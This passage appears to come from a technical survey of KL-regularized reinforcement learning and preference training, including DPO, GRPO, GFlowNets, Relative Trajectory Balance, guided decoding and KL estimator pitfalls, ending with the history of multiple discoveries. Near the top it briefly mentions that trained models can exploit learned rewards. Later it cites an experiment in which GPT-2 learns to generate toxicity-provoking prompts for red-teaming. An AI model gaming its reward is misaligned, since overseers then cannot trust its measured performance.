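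Ziegler's three reasons help explain the change. The second now matters much less because, as Lambert notes, checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones. The other two still matter. Kruszewski and colleagues found that GRPO with β = 0.1 kept far more of the original model's variety than GRPO without a penalty. And a correctness check doesn't define the rest of the task, just as a sentiment judgment didn't in 2019, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues' model could drift into other languages.

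Preference training methods vary more in whether they use a reference model. β cannot be zero in DPO, because the loss would then no longer depend on the policy. SimPO, a 2024 alternative, drops the reference model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token. Some recipes use a reference model in one stage and drop it in another. The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3, released in late 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with the reference model in the loss, and then reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

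## Later arrivals: flow networks, diffusion models and guided decoding

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample objects in proportion to a given score. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 as a way to generate many different good candidates, such as molecules worth testing, instead of a single best one. By 2024 this line of work had produced relative trajectory balance, a method for training models to sample from tilted distributions. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that its loss function is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of Trust-PCL, which reinforcement learning researchers at Google had published in 2017.

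### Flows through a network

*Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Deleu (2024), describes GFlowNets as suited to objects that have parts, such as graphs. The model builds each object one piece at a time. The name comes from a comparison with water, which enters at an empty starting state and spreads through the unfinished objects, with as much leaving each one as enters it. The amount that reaches a finished object x equals its score R(x). A sampler that picks each branch in proportion to its flow therefore ends at x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total flow.

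If the score is π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), the sampler produces the tilted distribution, and Z is its partition function. For the three replies in the first section at β = 1, 2.793 units of flow leave the start, and 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478 units reach the replies. When the objects are texts, the flow through an unfinished text is its reference probability times z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. Conservation of flow is then the linear Bellman equation with both sides multiplied by the unfinished text's reference probability.

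Molecules are harder to sample correctly than texts because the same molecule can be assembled by several routes. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning gives routes with equal scores the same weight, so it favors molecules with many routes. If two molecules have equal scores, but one has two routes and the other has one, it generates the one with two routes two-thirds of the time. GFlowNets correct for this by dividing each molecule's score among its routes.

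In 2022 Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed a training rule called trajectory balance. For every route, Z times the model's probability of taking it should equal the route's share of the score. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The routes can come from anywhere, including an older version of the model, so the method can learn off-policy, meaning from data that the current policy did not generate.

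### Balance relative to a pretrained model

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024) adapted this rule to diffusion models in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image or other object through many small random steps. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image x, because it is a sum over all the paths that lead to x. The probability of a single path τ is easy to compute, since it is the product of its steps' probabilities.

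Their method, Relative Trajectory Balance (RTB), therefore imposes a condition on paths:

Z π(τ) = π0(τ) R(x), with R(x) = exp(r(x)/β).

Summing both sides over all paths that end in x gives Z π(x) = π0(x) R(x), which defines the tilted distribution. The loss is again the squared logarithm of the ratio, and training adjusts Z along with the model. One can take an image already known to be good, add noise step by step, and train on the reversed path. This helps when the current model would almost never produce such an image.

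In one test, a text diffusion model had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, given the other four. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the original sentence, prompting scored 0.092 and RTB scored 0.156 after training on 1,000 examples. Supervised training on 50,000 examples scored 0.182. The researchers describe the generated sentences as generally poor, which they attribute to a weak pretrained model.

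### The same loss in 2017

*Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) trained policies for simulated robots. The most reliable algorithms at the time limited how far each update could move the policy, but they discarded their data after every update. Trust-PCL kept the limit and could reuse old data because the optimal policy and its values satisfy an equation along every path, whichever policy generated the path. Training minimizes the squared error in that equation.

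For a complete path with a fixed reference and no discounting, the two methods' errors are

RTB: log [ π0(τ)/π(τ) ] + r(x)/β − log Z

Trust-PCL: β log [ π0(τ)/π(τ) ] + r(x) − V,

where V is the estimated value of the starting state. Set V = β log Z, and the second error is β times the first. The squared losses then differ by a factor of β², or α² in the notation of Deleu and colleagues, who write α for β. The next table gives the errors for the three replies at β = 0.5, before any training, with the correct Z.

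| Reply | RTB error | Trust-PCL error | RTB error squared | Trust-PCL error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | −2.613 | −1.306 | 6.826 | 1.707 |
| Vague | −0.613 | −0.306 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Exact | 1.387 | 0.694 | 1.924 | 0.481 |

Each squared error in the last column is a quarter of the one beside it. A negative error means the policy gives the reply too often. Both errors are zero for every reply exactly when the policy is the tilted distribution, because the equation is a rearrangement of the exact solution. DPO starts from the same rearrangement but compares two replies so that Z cancels, whereas these methods estimate Z.

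Unlike earlier matches between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning, this one does not need the correction for objects with several routes, because the pretrained model's path probabilities already divide each object's score among its routes.

The equivalence covers the loss but not everything else in the 2017 algorithm. Trust-PCL's reference was a running average of the policy, with a mean age of about 100 training steps, so its influence faded as in Rawlik and colleagues' iteration. RTB instead keeps the pretrained model as a permanent reference. Trust-PCL also learned from short stretches of behavior, with estimated values at both ends and a discount on later rewards.

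The 2017 paper nevertheless already contained the special case. To set the penalty coefficient λ automatically, Nachum and colleagues assumed deterministic dynamics without discounting and wrote the optimal distribution over episodes as the reference distribution times exp(total reward/λ), divided by Z. They then searched for the λ that would give a chosen divergence. Ziegler and colleagues later pursued a similar goal with a controller that adjusted β after each update.

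The two methods also share a limitation. Nachum and colleagues noticed that a policy whose actions follow a single normal distribution cannot satisfy the equation on every path, so they replaced the squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to large errors. Most of RTB's diffusion models also take normally distributed steps, and its inventors had no bound on the error from using a finite number of steps. This error, which Rawlik and colleagues had pointed out in KL control, approaches zero as the steps become smaller.

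The equivalence paper came out sixteen months after RTB, from the same research community. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers and supervised Deleu's thesis. The thesis, dated August 2024, already has a section that pairs trajectory balance with path consistency learning, a predecessor of Trust-PCL that lacks the KL term. Another section covers relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence.

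### The test with 25 clusters

Venkatraman and colleagues had presented RTB as an alternative to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which they reported was inaccurate even on a toy problem. The problem uses a pretrained diffusion model that generates points on a plane, divided equally among 25 clusters. The target distribution keeps nine of the clusters, with relative weights from 4 to 15. RTB came close to this target, but REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, matched it poorly with a tuned KL penalty and collapsed without one.

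Deleu and colleagues traced the poor match to the word "reward". In the GFlowNet literature the reward is R, the multiplier itself. In reinforcement learning it is r, whose exponential gives the multiplier. The comparison had given R to REINFORCE as if it were r, which changed the optimum to

π0(x) exp( exp(r(x)) / β ) / Z.

At β = 1, the correct target probabilities for the three replies are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The second exponential changes them to 0.004, 0.014 and 0.982, so even a perfect algorithm would appear to have lost most of its variety. But the 16 clusters that the target excludes have an R near zero, so the mistake gives them a multiplier of exp(0), or 1, when it should be near zero. No adjustment of β could have produced the intended distribution.

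In Deleu and colleagues' rerun with the correct reward, REINFORCE recovered the target about as accurately as RTB, judging by plots of the samples. But the rerun also used the same exploratory training data as RTB, with weights to account for the mismatch with the current policy, and moved the KL term from the loss into the reward. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. The algebra alone establishes that the original comparison had the wrong target, but REINFORCE might still have missed clusters with the right target and no extra exploration.

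Moving the KL term into the reward should matter least. The original comparison used half the squared log ratio as its penalty, which has the same average gradient as the KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy. The move mainly reduces noise, because the algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each sample's reward.

The paper also proves that, when both methods learn from the current policy's own samples, RTB's gradient equals that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. The only difference is the baseline, the number each algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. REINFORCE usually computes it from the current batch, while RTB uses its running estimate of log Z. In principle, any advantage of RTB must therefore come from this baseline or from learning on data other than the current policy's samples. Deleu and colleagues expect methods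 like RTB and Trust-PCL to have clearer benefits on problems harder than the toy example, but they did not test such problems.

### Squared errors for language models

A language model generates each text along only one path, so the path condition reduces to a condition on whole texts. Several recent methods minimize the same squared error for language models. They differ mainly in where the texts come from and how they estimate Z.

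Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns from a fixed collection of answers, each with its own score, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. Richemond, Tang and colleagues proposed it in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) because such data are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A separate network estimates V for each prompt. The loss is the same as Trust-PCL's, with the whole answer treated as a single action.

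Estimating V well matters more here than in ordinary policy gradient training. When a policy learns from its own samples, subtracting any constant from the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. This is not true when the answers come from another source, and a wrong V moves the optimum. The theorem that the tilted distribution is the only optimum also requires the data to cover every answer the reference model could give, which no finite dataset does. Letting the policy and V share a network lowered DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. In its best form, DRO beat KTO, another method for single scored answers, in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Another language model judged the comparisons.

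Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, used the off-policy property for speed. Some processors generate answers continuously with slightly outdated copies of the policy, while another trains on the stored results. Instead of learning Z, the method takes a group of answers to the same prompt and averages

log π0(y) − log π(y) + r(y)/β.

At the optimum this quantity equals log Z for every answer, so the loss is its variance within the group. If the answers come from the current policy, the gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with the group average as the baseline.

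On grade-school mathematics, the system trained almost 50 times faster than the only existing method with comparable accuracy. In a test where GPT-2 learned to write prompts that provoke toxic replies, the system ran on four processors and was seven times faster than an earlier GFlowNet method that ran on one, but its prompts were less varied. The diversity score fell from 0.65 to 0.42, and rose only to 0.49 with 64 processors. Relying more on old data also hurt results on a summarization task, where the win rate fell from 0.82 to 0.67 when the share of training draws that favored recent answers was cut from 50% to 40%.

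| Method | Source of training examples | Estimate of Z | Reference to Trust-PCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Trajectory Balance | Any denoising paths | Learned number or group average | None |
| Direct Reward Optimisation | Fixed set of scored answers | Separate value network | None in the main text |
| Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony | Stored answers from recent policies | Group average | None |

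The first and third papers share several authors, including Venkatraman and Yoshua Bengio, so these are not three independent cases. Bartoldson and colleagues credit Korbak, Perez and Buckley for the Bayesian reading of the objective and GFlowNet research for the loss. Richemond and colleagues credit earlier work on "soft" reinforcement learning, including papers by Ziebart and Schulman, for the formula V = β log Z. Trust-PCL credits Peters, Rawlik and Kappen's group, among others, for the exponential link between policies and values, so a reader could have reached the control literature by following two citations.

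*FlowRL* (2025) described the training of reasoning models in terms of flows. It contrasts maximizing reward with matching the whole distribution of rewards through "flow balancing", and reports average gains on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. The contrast makes sense when training uses little or no KL penalty, but maximizing reward with a penalty is already a way to match a distribution, as the first section showed.

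### Judging an unfinished output

The quantity z from the linear Bellman equation also reappears in methods that leave the original model unchanged. Value-guided decoding estimates z and uses it to reweight each possible next token, as in the exact formula from the control section. The reweighting requires access to the model's token probabilities.

Sequential Monte Carlo instead runs many copies of the model at once and uses z to select among them. In the raft example from the control section, z is 0.3758 at the start, 0.5000 in the left channel and 0.2516 in the right. Of 1,000 drifting rafts, about 500 take each channel. A raft's weight is the new z divided by the old one, which is 1.33 on the left and 0.67 on the right. Drawing a new set of 1,000 rafts in proportion to these weights copies some rafts and discards others, without steering any. The new set has about 665 rafts on the left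 and 335 on the right, which are the optimal proportions.

Stephen Zhao and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to generate text under constraints. They called their learned estimate of future success a "twist" function, a term from sequential Monte Carlo. In *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), Hwang, Suri and colleagues point out that such methods for language models need the token probabilities, which companies with proprietary models generally don't provide. Their method needs only the finished actions. It runs several copies of an agent on the same task in parallel, uses a small separate model to estimate how well each is doing, and resamples to replace weak attempts with copies of strong ones. It beat prompting on simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting, and with enough copies it also beat agents trained with GRPO.

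The value in Hwang and colleagues' derivation is log z. They connect it to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, Levine's account of control as inference, Korbak, Perez and Buckley's Bayesian reading, and Zhao's twist functions. However, they train a model to predict the ordinary average reward, which is easier to learn but can differ greatly from log z. In the raft example, the average cost is 5 in the left channel and 1.5 in the right, so weights based on averages would keep only about 29 of 1,000 rafts on the left. Later weights can correct the proportions if they use the true outcomes, but then about two-thirds of the total weight rests on the 15 or so rafts that reach the dock. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the simpler prediction nevertheless performed well compared with the exact version.

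They also treat the environment's randomness as part of the policy, which made conditioning on success too optimistic in the control section. Here it is valid as long as the attempts really happen, because the procedure keeps a lucky attempt after it has occurred and does not assume that the luck will recur. This works for a simulated shop that can run many copies of the same visit, but it would not work for an agent that has only one chance to place a real order.

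### Steering diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the unfinished output is a noisy image x_t, and z is the average of exp(r/β) over the clean images that the pretrained model could make from it. The best correction to each denoising step points in the direction that increases log z fastest. In 2005, Kappen had derived the same rule for steering a particle, with ψ in place of z. His formula for a particle that must pass through one of two narrow gaps is the correction for a process that starts as pure noise and must end at one of two points.

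Classifier guidance, a common way to make an image model produce a chosen kind of image, uses this correction with the classifier's probability for the desired label as the multiplier. The average over clean images is difficult to compute, so a common shortcut applies the multiplier to the noisy image instead. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. In their test on single handwritten digits, the classifier gave the requested digit an average log-probability of about −2.1 for images from two guidance methods more refined than this shortcut, and −0.17 for images from RTB, which trains the model instead of correcting it during sampling.

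Reinforcement learning can also train the model, treating each denoising step as an action. DPOK, a 2023 method by Ying Fan and colleagues, maximizes a learned reward for images minus a KL penalty at every step. The penalties add up to the divergence between whole paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. Venkatraman and colleagues regard this as a source of bias that RTB avoids. But the proof in Deleu and colleagues' appendix implies that the exact optimum has no such bias. The optimal policy reaches each image by the same mixture of paths as the pretrained model, so the two divergences are equal.

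The proof assumes that the policy can choose the starting noise. Implementations usually leave it fixed, and the policy may then be unable to produce the tilted distribution, because some starting noise leads to better images than other noise. The problem disappears only if the later steps add enough randomness to erase the influence of the starting noise. RTB has the same problem when the starting noise is fixed.

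On Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, RTB earned at least as much reward as DPOK. A version of the reinforcement learning method without the penalty generally earned more reward than either but produced less varied images. Some researchers in this area use the vocabulary of control in their titles. Venkatraman and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Qinsheng Zhang and Yongxin Chen call their "path integral sampler" a stochastic control approach, and a 2024 paper in which Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues describe fine-tuning diffusion models as entropy-regularized control.

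## Where the methods are equivalent and where they part

Papers may call two of these methods equivalent in any of four senses. The methods may have the same optimum, which is the distribution each would reach with perfect optimization over all distributions. They may have the same expected gradient, so both take the same average step from any given policy. They may have the same loss, up to an additive constant and a positive factor, and so rank all policies identically. Or they may produce the same trained model in practice.

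Two methods with the same loss have the same optimum, but they are not guaranteed to produce the same trained model because real training runs are finite and noisy. The table gives the strongest proven relation between pairs of methods from the earlier sections.

| Pair | Strongest proved relation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized reward and reverse KL to the tilted distribution | Same loss | None on the policy class |
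| Relative Trajectory Balance and Trust-PCL | Same loss | Fixed reference, complete paths, no discount |
| Inverse Preference Learning and DPO | Same loss | Complete texts from one prompt, no discount |
| Relative Trajectory Balance and REINFORCE with a KL penalty | Same gradient | Samples come from the current policy |
| GDC and KL-penalized reward | Same optimum | GDC's weights λ define the reward |
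| RLHF and DPO | Same optimum | Correct preference model, full data coverage |
| Conditioning on success and KL-regularized control | Same optimum | Each action determines the next state |
| RLHF's penalty and GRPO's penalty | Different optima | |

The first row is the theorem of Korbak and colleagues, which requires unusually few conditions. The other relations fail, sometimes badly, when their conditions are not met.

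### When the policy cannot represent the target

GDC and RLHF can produce different policies even when they have the same tilted distribution as their target, because GDC minimizes the forward KL and RLHF minimizes the reverse KL. Both divergences have the same minimizer if the policy can represent the target, but otherwise their minimizers can be very different.

Suppose a model greets people with two words. The target gives "good morning" and "buenos días" probability 0.49 each, and the mixtures "good días" and "buenos morning" 0.01 each. A policy that sees the first word before choosing the second can match this exactly. If the policy must choose the two words independently, minimizing the forward KL gives each word its correct overall frequency. All four greetings then have probability 0.25, so half the output is mixtures. Minimizing the reverse KL instead makes the policy use mostly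 one language. About 95% of its greetings are then in English, say, nearly 5% are mixtures, and almost none are in Spanish.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast by fitting a bell curve to a target with two peaks. When a flexible distribution replaces the bell curve, minimizing either direction of the KL recovers both peaks. The paper concludes that the usual description of the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mass-covering" does not necessarily carry over to language models.

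One explanation for lost variety is that the objective's target distribution itself lacks it. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 10^43. Two correct answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions at every β, so the rarer one stays rarer. One proposed remedy is to raise the rewards of rare good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In the version of the three-reply example where the vague answer also earns 2, this adds 0.041 to the exact answer's reward at β = 0.1.

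*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite view, blaming the reverse KL itself and approximating the forward KL within groups of sampled answers. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because one concerns the exact solution and the other concerns how training approaches it. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the gradient of the reverse KL multiplies the reward by 1/β. When β is small, training is therefore close to plain reward maximization, even if the target distribution is varied. A run that stops early or never samples a rare answer can then lose variety that the exact solution would have kept.

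The labels are also a poor guide to which kind of training makes a model forget. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does, although minimizing a forward KL to its data might suggest the opposite. The forward KL makes the policy cover the new data but does not protect abilities the data leave out. Lambert cites a visual navigation study that tested models after changing how directions were expressed. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning had cut it to 1.3%.

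### Tilting a text and tilting its tokens

The tilted distribution reweights whole texts. It is tempting to reweight each token by its own reward instead, but this gives a different distribution. Consider texts of two tokens, where the first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference makes all four texts equally likely. Starting with A earns 1. Starting with B earns nothing, but following it with C earns 3. At β = 1, the two procedures give these probabilities:

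| Text | Total reward | Tilting the whole text | Tilting each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| AD | 1 | 0.102 | 0.366 |
| BC | 3 | 0.757 | 0.256 |
| BD | 0 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

The whole-text version has an expected reward of 2.48 and a KL-regularized objective of 1.89, compared with 1.50 and 1.25 for the token version. The token version favors A whatever the value of β, because the reward for choosing B arrives one token later.

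The exact rule from the control section tilts the first token's probability by its soft value, β log z. The soft value is 1 for A and 2.36 for B, which gives B the correct probability of 0.795.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a DPO policy has to learn the soft value of every token, whereas a reward model has to learn only how good a finished text is. The soft value depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, and can be much more complicated.

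In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward for the first token, a reward model can provably learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink at a rate of k log d / n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n once n is large. For 1,000 features of which ten matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The proof assumes the reward model searches specifically for solutions with few relevant features, which ordinary training does not do. But in an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, reward learning without this search also beat DPO's implied reward when comparisons were scarce.

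### What DPO needs from its comparisons

DPO and standard RLHF both assume the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that people choose the better of any two replies 73.1% of the time, however large the difference in quality. No rewards can then fit all three pairs. If people choose the exact answer over the middle reply 73.1% of the time, and the middle reply over the brush-off equally often, the model implies that they choose the exact answer over the brush-off 88.1% of the time. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which pairs the researchers collected. If they collected only neighboring pairs, the exact answer's reward is 2 higher than the brush-off's, and the optimal odds between them at β = 1 are 2.96. If they collected all three pairs equally often, the difference is 1.37 and the odds are 1.57. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change these results.

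Coverage is a separate requirement. In the earlier example, DPO could give almost any probability to the vague answer that nobody had compared. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this remains true even with infinite data. A policy that combines the optimal policy on the outputs the data cover with any policy on the others still minimizes the loss.

DPO and RLHF differ in how much data coverage they need. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, meaning data that cover whatever any policy might produce. RLHF with fresh samples needs only local coverage, of policies near the reference, because it measures the KL divergence on its own samples and can keep it small. An offline method can produce a policy whose reverse KL from the reference is infinite.

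This is compatible with *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), which proves that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima regardless of data coverage, provided that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the policy class contains the unrestricted optima. When coverage is poor, that set includes bad policies, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the optima training finds.

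In practice the reward model and the policy often differ in capacity. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF is at least as good as DPO if only the reward model can be exact, and that DPO is at least as good as RLHF if only the policy can be. They tested both cases on safety data with online DPO, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

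### Luck

DPO's derivation also relies on text having no random dynamics. For the raft whose paddle works at the first fork but not at the second, DPO's implied reward for a trip is the log ratio for the raft's one choice, plus a constant. Two trips that both go left therefore have the same implied reward, even if one reaches the dock and the other goes over the waterfall.

Suppose people compare many drifting trips, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the negative of the cost as the reward. A trip to the left beats a trip to the right 40.3% of the time, since the dock usually beats either bank and the waterfall almost always loses. DPO can fit only this one percentage, so at β = 1 its policy goes left with probability 0.403, and its expected damage is 2.91. The correct policy goes left with probability 0.029, and its expected damage is 1.60. DPO's policy is worse because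 the win rate doesn't capture how bad the waterfall is. A reward model that is given where each trip ended can learn this, and reinforcement learning can then average the reward over the random drift.

Inverse Preference Learning avoids the mistake in principle, because its formula for the reward keeps the average over next states. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in robot data that come from several policies. A segment of behavior can turn out badly through bad luck or because a poor policy produced it, and a learner that treats every segment as optimal confuses the two. The method labels each segment with the policy that produced it and scores the segment by its regret, the shortfall from the optimal policy's expected reward. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks with recorded data, but it needs the policy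 labels, which a comparison alone does not contain.

### Why fresh samples help

Online training often outperforms offline training even where the theory predicts equal performance. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on summaries of internet posts with the open Pythia models. Every run used the DPO loss with the same settings. For the online runs, the researchers trained a reward model on the same human comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the result to a human-written summary.

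| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online runs used no additional human judgments, and offline DPO and online DPO from the fine-tuned model took the same number of training steps. Sampling cannot create information about what people prefer, so the gain must come from making better use of the original comparisons.

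Data coverage alone does not explain the performance gap between online and offline algorithms. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that giving an offline algorithm a shuffled copy of all the data that an online run had generated hardly improved its performance. Shuffling breaks the link between a batch and the policy it should correct, so timing may matter more than total coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes DPO with each batch drawn from the current policy, so that coverage improves along with the policy, and proves fast convergence for large enough batches.

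*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favors the explanation that judging a summary may be simpler than writing one, after its experiments counted against five alternatives. If so, a neural network can learn a simple reward from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for such rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies. One result supports this explanation: a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of the summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

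If the explanation is right, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online DPO won 23.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. This fits the soft-value argument, because a token in a very short text has few later tokens to affect. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary hidden from the model. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. This result is weaker evidence, because a reward that depends on a hidden text is hard to learn, and a poor reward model would also close the gap. The explanation has passed more tests than its rivals, but it is not established, and the models tested are small.

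### Errors in the penalty's gradient

Two programs can also implement the same formula and optimize different things. Training software estimates the KL penalty from samples, and three estimates are common, all popularized by John Schulman. With t = π0(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log t

k2 = ½ (log t)²

k3 = t − log t − 1.

The estimators k1 and k3 average to exactly KL(π, π0) over the policy's own samples, and k3 is usually less noisy than k1. The average of k2 differs slightly from KL(π, π0).

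An accurate estimate of the penalty can still have the wrong gradient. When the policy changes, the average penalty changes both because the penalty on each text changes and because the policy produces different texts. Automatic differentiation captures only the first effect if the estimate is in the loss, while the policy gradient captures only the second if the estimate is subtracted from the reward.

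Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the resulting gradients. With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Putting k3 in the loss gives GRPO's penalty, whose average gradient is that of the reversed KL. Putting k2 in the loss gives exactly the right gradient on average, although k2 is an inaccurate estimate of the KL's value. Putting k1 in the reward also gives the right gradient, as the first section showed.

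The table below shows each version's average gradient for the three replies, at the exact solution for β = 1. Each number is the slope of the penalty with respect to a reply's logit, the score whose exponential determines its probability. The last column gives the training behavior that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed in language models in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

| Estimate and placement | Brush-off | Vague | Exact | Training |
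|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | −0.242 | −0.102 | 0.344 | Not tested |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | −0.321 | −0.008 | 0.329 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.079 | −0.094 | 0.015 | Partial or complete collapse |

The gradients in the first two rows exactly cancel the reward's gradient at the tilted distribution, so training stays there. With k3 in the loss, training moves the probabilities from 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, where it stops. With k3 in the reward, training never settles, because the gradient in that row is the gradient of KL(π, π0) − KL(π0, π), which falls without limit as the policy's probability of any reply that the reference would give approaches zero. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and noise, and this calculation shows how destructive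 the bias is.

They compared the two stable versions after training on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave scores that were, in relative terms, 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on university science questions than k3 in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantages were 15.9% and 3.7%. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001. They suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference. The difference became large when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 barely reduced it.

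They also found an error that depends on the order of tokens. Many programs compute a separate penalty for each token and differentiate it alone, which ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones. In the two-token example, the optimal policy diverges by a further 0.50 after B and not at all after A. A token-level loss does not penalize the choice of B for this later divergence. Accounting for later divergence made the imitation run converge faster.

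*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all of these estimates become biased when the samples come from an older copy of the policy. Even so, in Shah and colleagues' runs with delayed samples, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k3 in the loss unstable for diffusion language models and recommends k2.

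### Differences of algorithm and differences of problem

A difference between two methods is algorithmic if it would disappear with unlimited samples, perfect optimization and a policy that can represent any distribution. The choices between forward and reverse KL toward a fixed target and between Relative Trajectory Balance and REINFORCE are algorithmic in this sense. Most of the advantage of online over offline DPO is too, provided that the comparisons cover every output and people choose as the preference model assumes. If the source of comparisons leaves out some outputs, more comparisons from it will not cover them, so the method needs different data.

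Reversing the KL in the penalty changes the optimal policy, and so does tilting tokens by their immediate rewards, conditioning on lucky outcomes, or replacing the reference with the latest policy. Using the k3 estimator in the loss instead of only logging it also changes the optimal policy, even though its value is still a correct estimate of the KL divergence. Switching from PPO to Relative Trajectory Balance affects the speed and reliability of training.

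## What counts as an independent discovery

Researchers in KL control, RLHF, text generation and flow networks all worked with the tilted distribution, and several of them derived it themselves. Their derivations count as independent discoveries if they found the same thing and each group found it without learning it from the others. Sociologists and historians of science have argued about both conditions since the 1920s, mostly about much larger discoveries.

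### The case that discoveries are inevitable

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Famous examples of this pattern are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

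Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called such cases multiples. By 1961 he had found 261 of them, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, singletons, the discoveries made only once, need a special explanation. When one scientist publishes, others who were close to the same result usually stop, so a singleton may be a discovery that others would also have made. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, since it would explain why scientists worry so much about being first. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died, so they did not stop anyone else's work, and other people made them again.

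Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also counts a discovery as a multiple when somebody else had made it years before. In a passage quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, he argues that two discoveries far apart in calendar time can still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if the societies that produced them had reached a similar state of knowledge. He thought late rediscovery happens because a published result can go unnoticed until someone reports it again. *What's in a name?* describes a concept that biochemists first called "fluctuation fit" and later rediscovered as "conformational selection". Merton's own thesis was also a rediscovery, and he lists Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among those who had already stated it.

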